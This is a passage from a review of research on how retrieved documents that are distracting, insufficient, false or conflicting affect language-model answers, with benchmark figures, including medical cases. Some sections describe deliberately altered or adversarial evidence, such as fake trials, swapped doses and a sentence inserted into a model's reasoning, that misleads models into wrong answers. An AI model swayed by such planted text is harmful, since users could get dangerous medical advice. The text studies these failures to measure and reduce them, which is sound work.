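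Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments and got nearly the same numbers. They then changed the settings step by step. The original instructions told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained it. The software cut off every reply after 15 tokens, and it supplied everything as plain text, without the conversation format that chat models learn in training. This is what happened to Llama-3-8B's accuracy:

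| Settings | Correct passage alone (%) | With 14 random passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat format added | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit also raised to 100 tokens | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Length and "NO-RES" instructions also removed | 87.0 | 85.1 |

Going down the rows, random passages seem to raise accuracy greatly, then lower it greatly, then raise it a little, and finally lower it slightly. In the original setting with only the correct passage, 73.6% of the model's replies were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. Adding random passages made such replies rarer, which raised accuracy for a reason that had little to do with understanding the evidence. In the second row, the main remaining problem was the 15-token limit. Cut-off replies made up 46.0% of the wrong answers with the correct passage alone and 73.6% with 14 random passages.

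Three of the newer models, Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did best with the correct passage alone even under the original settings. Mazuryk and colleagues tested five models, and with the settings in the last row, adding 14 random passages lowered every model's score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The original study had compressed its models to save memory, but Mazuryk and colleagues ruled this out as the cause of the effect, which also appeared at higher precision.

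The contradiction therefore mostly disappears. Random text compensated for badly chosen settings, and under ordinary settings it is nearly harmless if the correct passage is next to the question. However, Qwen2.5-7B still gained 2 points from random text when given a different instruction. Mazuryk and colleagues also tested their improved settings on random passages placed before a correct one, whereas the 35% came from mixing random passages with search results. The same cause likely explains the 35%, but this experiment does not establish it.

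Their work also casts doubt on the absolute numbers in the table of positions. Given only the correct passage, Llama-2-7B scored 56.4% in that table and 81.3% under the improved settings. The comparison between distracting and random text of equal length is more trustworthy, and the later results from Amiraz and colleagues support it.

### Deciding whether the documents are enough

Distraction experiments usually leave the right passage in place, but Jain and Vedam also removed it. They tested Qwen-3 8B on 200 HotpotQA questions, many of which require facts from two articles. Its accuracy fell from 58.5% to 28.5% when they deleted one key passage. GPT-5.2's fell from 69% to 48% on 100 questions. In 7 of 51 cases, removing either of two supporting passages alone was harmless, but removing both made the answer fail.

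These figures do not show how safely the models failed. After one deletion, Qwen-3 8B sensibly replied "Unknown" to a question about a county's population, but Jain and Vedam's accuracy measure counted this the same as an invented number. A safety test needs to count abstentions separately and determine when they are appropriate.

Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context serves the second purpose. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate it with a question about which famous laboratory had the room that the "404" error on web pages is named after. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page is highly relevant but insufficient, whereas a passage placing room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient.

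Documents can be sufficient to answer a question when the answer requires combining facts, but not when it requires guessing a connection. If the only relevant fact in the documents is that Bob's mother was born in New York, they are insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. They become sufficient if they also establish that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

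Human experts applied this definition to 115 question-context pairs chosen to be difficult. Joren and colleagues then tested whether software could reproduce the experts' labels. Given instructions and one worked example, but no answer key, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the experts on 93% of the pairs. Checking whether the text contained the known answer matched their labels on 81%, and missed about a quarter of the sufficient contexts. Cuconasu and colleagues had sorted their passages with this kind of check, so some of their "distracting" passages may have contained the answer in other words.

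Joren and colleagues gave the same 115 questions to five models from 2024. The experts had labelled 63 of the contexts sufficient and 52 insufficient. The results are percentages of each group:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
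| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Models' accuracy with sufficient context poorly predicted how often they gave wrong answers without it. The three models in the top rows were almost equally accurate when the context was sufficient. When the context was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers more than twice as often as GPT-4o. Claude gave the fewest wrong answers of the five models with sufficient context, 2 in 63, but gave 19 in 52 with insufficient context. The groups are small, so one answer changes a rate by about 2 percentage points.

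When the context was insufficient, all five models abstained more often than they gave wrong answers. On larger public question sets, where Gemini supplied the labels, Joren and colleagues found that models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that require several facts. The rate at which models guess depends heavily on the questions, so a hospital could not rely on a rate measured on a general benchmark. Insufficient contexts are also common in such benchmarks, making up 55% of the MuSiQue set, whose questions combine two to four facts.

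Models can also answer correctly when the retrieved documents are insufficient. On the larger sets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, or the question allowed only "yes" or "no". In other cases the documents supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest in training. A model that always abstained when the documents were insufficient would give none of these correct answers.

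### How adding documents reduces abstention

Joren and colleagues also found that the models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%.

A drop in abstentions is not bad in itself, since retrieval is meant to let a model answer more questions. The worry is that models also stop abstaining when the documents do not settle the question. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the first percentage covers the whole set of questions, while the second covers only those where the search failed, which may well have been harder to begin with. The effect of adding insufficient documents could therefore be considerably smaller than the sixfold increase suggests.

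A cleaner comparison uses the same 500 questions throughout, although it combines sufficient and insufficient contexts. On MuSiQue, giving Llama 3.1 8B documents raised its correct answers from 2.8% to 19.6%, but also raised its wrong answers from 20.8% to 26.8%. Abstentions fell from 76.4% to 53.6%. The rise in wrong answers should concern anyone deploying such a system, but it did not occur in every case. On HotpotQA, the same model's wrong answers fell slightly, from 24.2% to 22.8%. Mistral 7B's wrong answers fell on both sets, by 4 and 16 points. Without documents, Mistral had rarely abstained and had often answered wrongly, so it had few abstentions to turn into new errors and many existing errors to correct.

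Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may increase a model's confidence, though they did not test this directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, offer an explanation based on training. If every training example contains the evidence for its answer, the training objective does not measure how a model handles inputs without evidence. A model that would abstain on such inputs gets the same score as one that would guess, so training does not favor abstaining.

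Their experiment fits this account. They prepared 863 questions in two versions, one with the supporting documents and one with only distracting documents. After training to answer correctly despite distractors, Qwen3-8B answered an average of 66.1% of the questions correctly when the supporting documents were present, but it still answered every question when they were missing.

The model had also answered every unsupported question before this training, so the training did not create the problem, but it failed to remove it. Without the training, an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut the share of unsupported questions that the model answered to 33% on average across four question sets. The share was between 7% and 17% on three of the sets but 99.6% on TriviaQA, possibly because the model knew many of the trivia answers from earlier training. Li and colleagues count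 any answer without documentary support as a failure, even a correct one, so these percentages are not error rates.

Instructions to abstain can also reduce the number of correct answers when the evidence is good. Mazuryk and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to say they were unsure if they did not know. Given only the correct passage, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.1% with this prompt and 87.1% with one that lacked the instruction. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. Newer closed models also gave fewer correct answers when researchers told them to check whether their evidence was sufficient.

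### One hundred questions with and without documents

The earlier example of a system that abstains less did not show where its new errors came from. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first without documents and then with them. The search finds sufficient context for 60 of the questions and insufficient context for the other 40.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions, closed-book | 30 | 4 | 26 |
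| The same 60, sufficient documents | 54 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 questions, closed-book | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| The same 40, insufficient documents | 12 | 22 | 6 |
| **All 100, closed-book** | **40** | **10** | **50** |
| **All 100, with documents** | **66** | **27** | **7** |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 66%, but wrong answers also rise, from 10 to 27. If the high-risk share of errors stays the same, high-risk errors also become 2.7 times as common. A user who gets an answer has less reason to trust it, because only 71% of the new answers are correct (66 of 93), compared with 80% of the closed-book answers (40 of 50).

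There were 43 fewer abstentions, 26 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. Accuracy reflects only the increase in correct answers, because abstentions and wrong answers both score zero.

Nearly all the new errors come from the 40 questions that the documents did not settle. A more careful system could use the documents for the first 60 questions and keep its closed-book behaviour for the rest. It would get 64 right and 11 wrong, and abstain on 25. The system that always uses its documents gets 66 right and 27 wrong, so a developer who chose between the two by accuracy would pick it, gaining 2 correct answers and 16 wrong ones.

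A score that subtracts something for each wrong answer can correct this. Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones, and λ the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one:

score = C − λW

When λ is 0, the score is just accuracy. The closed-book system scores 40 − 10λ and the system with documents scores 66 − 27λ, so they are equal when λ = 26/17, or about 1.5. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, adding the documents made this system worse.

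The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue gives a threshold of 2.8, since its correct answers rose by 16.8 points and its wrong ones by 6.0. Unlike in the invented case, the answers it gave became more reliable, with 42% of them correct instead of 12%. Whether retrieval helped depends on the use. It clearly did for a trivia game, but for questions about drug doses, a wrong answer could easily do more than 2.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

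## Documents that contradict what the model knows

A model can fall back on its parametric knowledge when retrieved passages are distracting or missing, but when a passage contradicts that knowledge, the model has to choose between them, and either may be wrong. Researchers usually study this choice by asking a model a question without documents, then asking it again with a document that gives a different answer.

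Early results on how often models follow a passage that contradicts their training seemed incompatible. When Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, models kept the answer from their training about 47% of the time. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave models freshly written false passages, the models followed about 96% of them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, compares the two figures and attributes the gap to the quality of the false text.

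### Coherent text and well-known facts

Xie and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama-2. They first had each model answer a question closed-book and write the background to its answer, which they took as a record of its parametric knowledge. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. The researchers dropped a question if the passage did not clearly support the new answer, or if the model changed its answer when given its own background text as evidence. For the remaining questions, the model received the contradicting passage and had to choose between its old answer, the new one and "uncertain".

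They measured how often a model kept its old answer with the memorisation ratio,

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c),

where f_m counts the answers from memory and f_c the answers from the contradicting text. With two contradicting passages and nothing on the other side, the ratio on simple factual questions was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

Xie and colleagues also tried swapping single names, as Longpre's group had. In one edited text, London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", probably because the mention of the monument revealed the edit. Larger models kept their original answers more often than smaller ones of the same family, which fits this explanation if larger models are better at detecting the mismatch.

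The low ratios include cases in which the passage corrected a model's mistake, so they do not mean that false text deceived the models nine times in ten. GPT-4 had answered 48.7% of the factual questions wrongly before it saw any documents, and Xie and colleagues kept those questions in the test. In one of their examples, a model wrongly names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage correctly names Otto Preminger. The instructions also told the models to answer from the evidence.

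Prior belief mattered more when something in the input supported it. After Xie and colleagues replaced one of the two contradicting passages with one that agreed with the model's memory, GPT-4's ratio rose from 8.9% to 65.4%. The ratio reached about 80% on questions about the most popular subjects.

Jeripity Venkata found the same pattern in newer models, using 450 questions mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came after a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a second version, the conversation already contained the model's own closed-book answer, and the false sentence was then presented as a "new source". The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

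In the second version, where the model's own answer was already in the conversation, models were less likely to follow a false sentence about a famous fact than about an obscure one. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, followed the false sentence on 84.6% of obscure facts and 53.8% of famous ones. In the first version, without that answer, popularity made little difference for four of the five models. Ordinary RAG resembles the first version because the documents arrive before the model has answered.

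A bare sentence has no arguments or polished style, so coherent text may be persuasive mainly because it leaves out clues such as the Washington Monument. The 98% and 99% figures probably also overstate how easily the models would accept a falsehood in other settings, because someone who reads a sentence about a film's director and then a quiz question about the same film would assume the sentence is meant to be used.

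Popularity may also be a poor guide for medicine. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as the measure, but those questions concerned mostly stable facts. If the first result holds for treatment guidelines, documents would be least likely to change models' answers where retrieval is most needed.

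No simple mechanism inside a model settles these conflicts. Researchers have identified attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) that favour either memory or context. But *Memory vs. Context?* reviews experiments in which the same head switched from one to the other when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

### How wrong a document can be before the model rejects it

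For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. Numbers ranged from a tenth to ten times the true value, and a name like Bob Green became "Rob Greene" in a slight change or "Blob Lawnface" in an extreme one.

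Wu and colleagues included questions that the model had answered wrongly and the document answered correctly. Without them, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document. The table gives percentages for the cases in which exactly one source was right. The remaining answers matched neither source.

| Model | False document: kept right answer | False document: followed it | True document: kept wrong answer | True document: followed it |
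|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 4.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 5.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 7.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 4.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 4.1 | 79.3 |

Claude Opus followed about half as many false documents as GPT-4o but just as many true ones. A model can therefore resist false evidence without becoming less willing to learn from true evidence. However, many of the false documents were absurd, which made them easy to reject.

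The further a document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it, so moderate errors are the most dangerous. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o switched to the document's answer when the document gave 30 mg or 45 mg, but kept its own when the document gave 300 mg.

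A model also followed documents less often when it had assigned a high probability to its closed-book answer. In the steepest case, the chance of following the document fell 4.5 points for each 10-point rise in that probability. Surrounding text also weakened a false document's influence. Adding four related documents reduced how often GPT-4o followed the false one from 58% to 38%.

Wu and colleagues used the link with confidence to build a simple correction. It keeps the model's closed-book answer when that answer's probability ranks higher than the probability of the answer the model gives with the document. With the two kinds of conflict weighted equally, the correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Answers that wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of all answers, but answers that wrongly stuck to memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

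### What instructions can change

The prompt's wording can make a model more or less likely to follow a document that contradicts what it knows. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents less when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to adhere to them strictly. The models Jeripity Venkata tested almost always followed the false sentence when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

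Instructions to ignore a passage fail often enough that nobody should rely on them as a safeguard. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to ignore an accompanying passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradicting passage, and 33.7% with a plausible one. In one example, the model's own answer is that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The plausible alternative is Martian gravity, and the implausible one is a witch's dance party.

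The 33.7% figure shows how poorly the model followed the instruction. It doesn't measure how often the model accepted falsehoods, because Sun and colleagues took the plausible passages from collections in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, and counted the model as right only if it repeated its original view. The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, also failed often. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's knowledge.

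Adding an explanation of why the model's view was wrong made the model rely more on the passage, but so did repeating the passage several times. Repetition adds no evidence, so this effect is a reason to remove duplicates from a document store.

### The same records, clean and altered

Chen and colleagues used Epi-Scale, their collection of 2,250 questions from three public datasets, to measure how much harm false evidence does. Each question comes with its original context and an altered version. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the alterations, which fall into four equal groups: swapped names, shifted dates, logical contradictions and added distracting evidence.

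With ordinary RAG instructions, the same Gemini model answered 84.9% of the clean records correctly and 63.0% of the altered ones. Contradictions (56.0%) and swapped names (58.4%) lowered accuracy more than shifted dates or distractors (both 68.8%). Even with altered records, the model did better than the 44.7% it scored closed-book, probably because many alterations changed one claim and left other evidence for the answer in place. This kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles documents that are false throughout.

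Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) scored between 76.0% and 79.4% on the altered records. They may be more robust than Gemini, or Gemini may have written alterations that are especially likely to mislead Gemini.

To test a worst case, Chen and colleagues took 500 questions that invite a common misconception and supplied the misconception itself as the only document. Gemini answered 15.0% of them correctly. The researchers did not also ask these questions without a document, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers the document caused.

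Telling Gemini to use the context but override it when it conflicts with established facts raised accuracy on the altered records from 63.0% to 73.5%. A longer procedure raised it to 78.1%. This procedure required the model to state the document's answer and its own, compare them, identify the claim behind any conflict, and then decide. But it also lowered accuracy on clean records from 84.9% to 67.2%. Compared with the original prompt, the longer procedure would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the documents were altered, and few operators would keep such a collection.

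The procedure also produces a written account of how the model resolved the conflict, which can be misleading. When Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence into this account declaring full trust in the context and denying any conflict, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the Claude models' accuracy barely changed. The written reasoning apparently had little effect on the Claude models' answers, although the procedure had raised their accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

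### Real trials with the treatment replaced

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (July 2026), Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues tested whether models would also accept evidence that, unlike an altered date or dose, no clinician could take seriously.

The source material was 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts combine the results of trials of a treatment. Each question is whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with the treatment compared with an alternative, and comes with about two trial reports on average. GPT-5-mini replaced every mention of the treatment in the questions and reports and left everything else unchanged, including the results.

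Each question got four replacements. The first was a nonsense word, such as "blirbex", that a model has no prior information about. The second was a real medical treatment, usually for a different condition. The third was an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card. The fourth was a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas or heroin, with "toxic dose" added if the substance is deadly only in an overdose. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the toxic versions, so the finished set, MedCounterFact, has 809 items.

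Mo and colleagues tested nine models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Llama 4 Maverick, two versions of OLMo 3 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical version of Qwen. Five have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none is among the leading models of December 2026. In one format, the models answered "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". In a second, they wrote freely, and another model sorted their replies into these four categories.

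The study's two main measures are the share of "uncertain" answers and evidence adherence, which is the share of answers that match what the Cochrane experts concluded about the real treatment. Always answering "no difference" would score 46% on adherence, so the useful comparison is between scores for real and replaced treatments.

Without the trial reports, replacing the treatment made models answer "uncertain" more often and match the experts less often. With the reports, both rates stayed about the same as for the real treatment, and results for toxic substances were similar to those for nonsense words. Asking the models to answer as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference.

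Models did slightly better when told to question the plausibility of the claims and to lean towards "uncertain" when the evidence looked weak or implausible. "Uncertain" answers became more common overall, though they generally stayed below 40%. A sceptical reader should doubt a trial of mustard gas far more than a trial of a real drug, but under this instruction, replacing the real treatment with an implausible one raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. Neither size nor medical training made a model clearly more sensitive to the replacement.

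Mo and colleagues could read the answer probabilities of some models, and these showed much the same pattern. OLMo 3 7B Instruct spread its probability over several answers when it had no reports, but adding reports concentrated it on one answer before the model generated any text, and the probability of "uncertain" fell to almost zero. OLMo's reasoning version, by contrast, became slightly less confident with reports. Even under the sceptical instruction, the median probability that models gave their chosen answer was above 90%.

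#### What the models wrote before answering

Mo and colleagues also checked whether the models' written reasoning acknowledged that something was wrong. It rarely did so explicitly without trial reports, and almost never with them. In one exception, a model given an article about cocaine in an HIV treatment wrote that nobody would use it that way and questioned the article's reliability. More often, models reinterpreted the odd detail, as when one wrote that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. When toxic substances came with evidence, up to 80% of the responses showed no awareness of a problem.

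Models recognized everyday objects most often in their reasoning, but these objects made their final answers only slightly more uncertain. This may be because the models reinterpreted the objects. A model that interprets "SIM card" as some surgical material has no further reason to express uncertainty about the trial.

The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B missed even absurdities within a document. In one altered trial, patients alternate between a sham procedure and liver transplantation, then relapse soon after the transplantation "stops". The model praised the design and suggested that the treatment might need to be ongoing.

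#### The toaster

In a case study, Mo and colleagues examined how Qwen2.5-7B represents the word "toaster" in the altered reports. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell everyday objects from medical treatments using the model's internal representation of each word, then applied it to each mention of "toaster". After about six mentions, the model consistently represented the word as a treatment. This did not happen when they scattered "toaster" through random sentences from clinical trials.

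They interpret this as a rapid loss of the model's original knowledge. That goes further than the evidence, which covers one word in one small model. In the altered trials, "toaster" is always what doctors give patients, whereas in the random sentences it replaces unrelated nouns and has no consistent role. The probe may have detected that role. A person reading the same trials would also treat "toaster" as the name of a treatment, without forgetting what toasters are.

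Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged implausible or dangerous evidence, and the model received the warning with the reports. In the second, the model answered closed-book, then received its answer alongside the evidence. Both remedies made the reasoning more alert and slightly increased uncertainty, but the models still tended to follow reports that the warning had flagged as anomalous.

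### Should a model follow its documents?

RAG is meant to make models follow documents, and the figures from *ClashEval* strongly support doing so. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. If every document were false, it would keep about a third of the answers it had right without a document and score roughly 15%. Retrieval would therefore improve its accuracy as long as fewer than about 60% of the documents were false. For drug doses, where it knew more without documents, the same estimate puts this threshold at about 42%, assuming it resists false doses as often as other false answers.

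The argument against always following retrieved documents is that the model would no longer use its parametric knowledge, which is the only safeguard against false passages in standard RAG. The 60% estimate also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong Olympic record.

The olanzapine question puts both positions to the test, since the same model met a surprising true document and two dangerous false ones:

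| The document gives | Always follow it | Always keep memory | What GPT-4o did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg (true) | 30 mg | 20 mg | 30 mg |
| 45 mg (false) | 45 mg | 20 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg (false) | 300 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg |

A model that always follows the document gives the right maximum dose once and a dangerous one twice. A model that always relies on its memory never gives a dangerously high maximum here, but it never gives the right one either, and its answer would have been harmful if it had remembered 45 mg. GPT-4o's behaviour was the best of the three, but it still repeated the false 45 mg. Only a second source could distinguish the true increase from the false one, because nothing in the model's own knowledge clearly separates them.

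A rule against accepting evidence for poisons would also suppress arsenic trioxide, which saves lives as a treatment for one form of leukaemia. A model that had learned only that arsenic kills would have no more basis for accepting trials of this drug than trials of mustard gas. Nonsense words pose the same problem, because a model can't tell a made-up name like "blirbex" from the name of a drug approved after its training. RAG is meant to let models use good trials of drugs they don't know, so a high rate of adherence is much less worrying for nonsense words than for bowling balls.

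Both kinds of mistake can occur in the same field. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 28 models apply a drug warning when a patient's details call for it and withdraw it when the details remove the reason for it. The models applied warnings correctly 57.7% of the time but withdrew them correctly only 37.1%. Training models to be more suspicious of information that contradicts a known danger could make them even worse at withdrawing warnings.

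Mo and colleagues note that following the documents is usually desirable, but argue that a model should question improbable evidence as a health professional would. They do not prescribe how to treat every strange document. Sun and colleagues argue that the right behaviour depends on the task. A model should repeat a text's false claim when asked to extract what the text says, but not when asked for its own knowledge.

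An example from Sun and colleagues shows that an answer can be correct as a reading exercise but alarming as a reply to someone with a toothache. A deliberately bad text recommends sanding down the decayed tooth and applying motor oil. The question is whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the expected answer, based on the text, is yes. One model answered by repeating the text's remedies. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked this wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the answer agreed with the text.

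MedCounterFact is closer to the reading exercise. Its questions are about what the supplied studies found when they compared two things, not whether a patient should take heroin. Nearly half of the original conclusions were "no difference", and a model that reports that mustard gas did no better than a placebo is not recommending it. The adherence rates therefore do not measure how often these models would advise a person to take poison.

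They do show that answers lacked warnings a careful expert would have added, and users do not always make clear whether they want a summary or advice. The safeguard was also not strong without documents. When GPT-5-mini was asked to compare sarin, a nerve agent, with ordinary support for managing one's own illness, it replied that the improvement was the same.

A model can partly avoid choosing between a document and its own knowledge by reporting what the document states and noting the conflict. For olanzapine, it would give the document's figure, mention the 20 mg figure from its training and advise the reader to check. Checking takes a minute if the document is right and gives the reader a chance to catch the error if it is wrong. However, people stop reading warnings that appear too often, and a patient may wrongly dismiss a correct new guideline because of the caveat.

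Since warnings in the input did so little, Mo and colleagues expect the solution will have to come from training. *MediEval* (2026) offers some support for this. It scores medical statements separately on whether they agree with medical knowledge and whether they fit the patient's record. Training that penalised unsafe confusions more heavily raised the base model's macro-F1, which gives each type of answer equal weight, by 16.4 points.

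## Documents that contradict one another

GPT-4o could not tell a true rise in the olanzapine limit from a false one without a second source. But a second source may contradict the first, and then the model can't choose between them by simply trusting the documents. Readers using a traditional search engine compare the sources themselves. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, by Yuan, Kong and colleagues, points out that in a RAG system the model has to resolve the disagreement.

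### Why documents disagree and what a good answer does

Documents contradict one another for different reasons, and no single way of answering suits them all. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *(D)RAGged Into a Conflict*, make this argument and define a desired answer for each kind of conflict. For medical questions, five causes matter most:

| Cause | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
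| Outdated guidance | The 2009 and 2022 aspirin guidelines | Follows the current guideline and mentions the change |
| Studies of unequal quality | A small, unblinded trial finds a risk that another trial does not | Gives the better study more weight, or states that the effect is uncertain |
| Different patients | Aspirin before a first heart attack and after one | Gives the advice for this patient, or both with their conditions |
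| Ambiguous question | "When was Michael Jordan born?" | Gives 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor |
| Plain error | A page gives 1998 for the basketball player | Leaves the error out |

The model has to identify why the documents disagree before it can choose how to respond. If it always chose one answer, it would fail on the two Michael Jordans, and if it always reported every answer, it would repeat the 1998 error.

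When nothing in the documents explains a disagreement, the model should report what the sources disagree about without choosing between them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) allows its models to label a claim as conflicting only if passages contradict each other on the same assertion and nothing resolves the contradiction, such as a correction, a later date or a different person of the same name. Experts also disagree on some questions. Wan, Wallace and Klein, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, use the example of whether aspartame is linked to cancer. An answer should report both sides of such a dispute, but giving them equal space would mislead if one had much weaker evidence.

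### Majority and order

None of the experiments below rated how harmful the wrong answers were. Nearly all scored only whether answers were correct, and the Australian study of medicines measured only how closely an answer resembled a reference text.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a benchmark that combines ambiguity, error and irrelevant text. It has 500 questions about names that several people or things share. Each question has one to three right answers, each supported by one to three passages. For each question, the researchers added up to two passages in which they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality passages. The average question comes with 5.5 passages, 3.8 of which support a right answer. A reply counts as correct only if it contains every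 right answer and none of the planted wrong ones.

Llama-3.3-70B scored 32.6%, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.6% when given all the passages. Without any documents, the three models scored between 2.5% and 5.8%, so the documents helped a great deal despite their errors. The best result with MADAM-RAG, Wang and colleagues' method for resolving conflicts, was 34.4%.

These low scores do not measure how often the models repeated a falsehood, because a reply that omits one of three right answers fails just like a reply that includes a planted error. Wang and colleagues consider the planted error more harmful.

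Two smaller experiments tested Llama-3.3-70B on 200 questions each. In the first, every passage was true and every question had two right answers. One answer always had a single supporting passage, while the other had one, two or three. Accuracy fell by up to 8% as the support became more uneven, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model increasingly giving only the better-supported answer. In the second experiment, each right answer had one supporting passage, and the researchers added one to three passages promoting a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 46%.

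Conflicting documents can make a model less accurate than it is with no documents. On 1,000 questions from another benchmark, FaithEval, each with one right answer and inconsistent passages, GPT-4o-mini scored 31% without the passages and 21% with them. Qwen2.5-72B improved with the passages, from 26.4% to 38.5%.

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling hid three mutually exclusive statements in long documents. Models almost always picked one with confidence and didn't mention the contradiction. The models favoured statements that were repeated or came late in the text.

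Other experiments differ on which position helps. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that early evidence anchors the answer and that later reasoning fails to override it. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), putting the correct evidence first notably helped Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B, while models built for reasoning were generally less sensitive to order. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), swapping the order of two contradictory health documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the answers from six open-weight models. Because the favoured position varies by model, an operator can't solve the problem with one fixed order of passages. An answer that changes with the order also suggests that the model had no good basis for it.

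### Helpful and harmful health documents

In the master's thesis *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, Amirshahi (2026) asks whether models reason about evidence or mainly follow its stance, meaning the side it takes. The thesis combines two studies. One, on health, also appeared as the paper *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025), which gives detailed figures.

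The researchers used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already sorted web documents on each question into helpful ones, which agree with the medical consensus, and harmful ones, which contradict it. The researchers added six kinds of false document written by language models. In the most damaging kind, the model received only the question and the wrong position to defend. Another model then judged whether each answer took the right side. These are the percentages of right answers to the 27 general questions when they were worded neutrally and came with at most one document:

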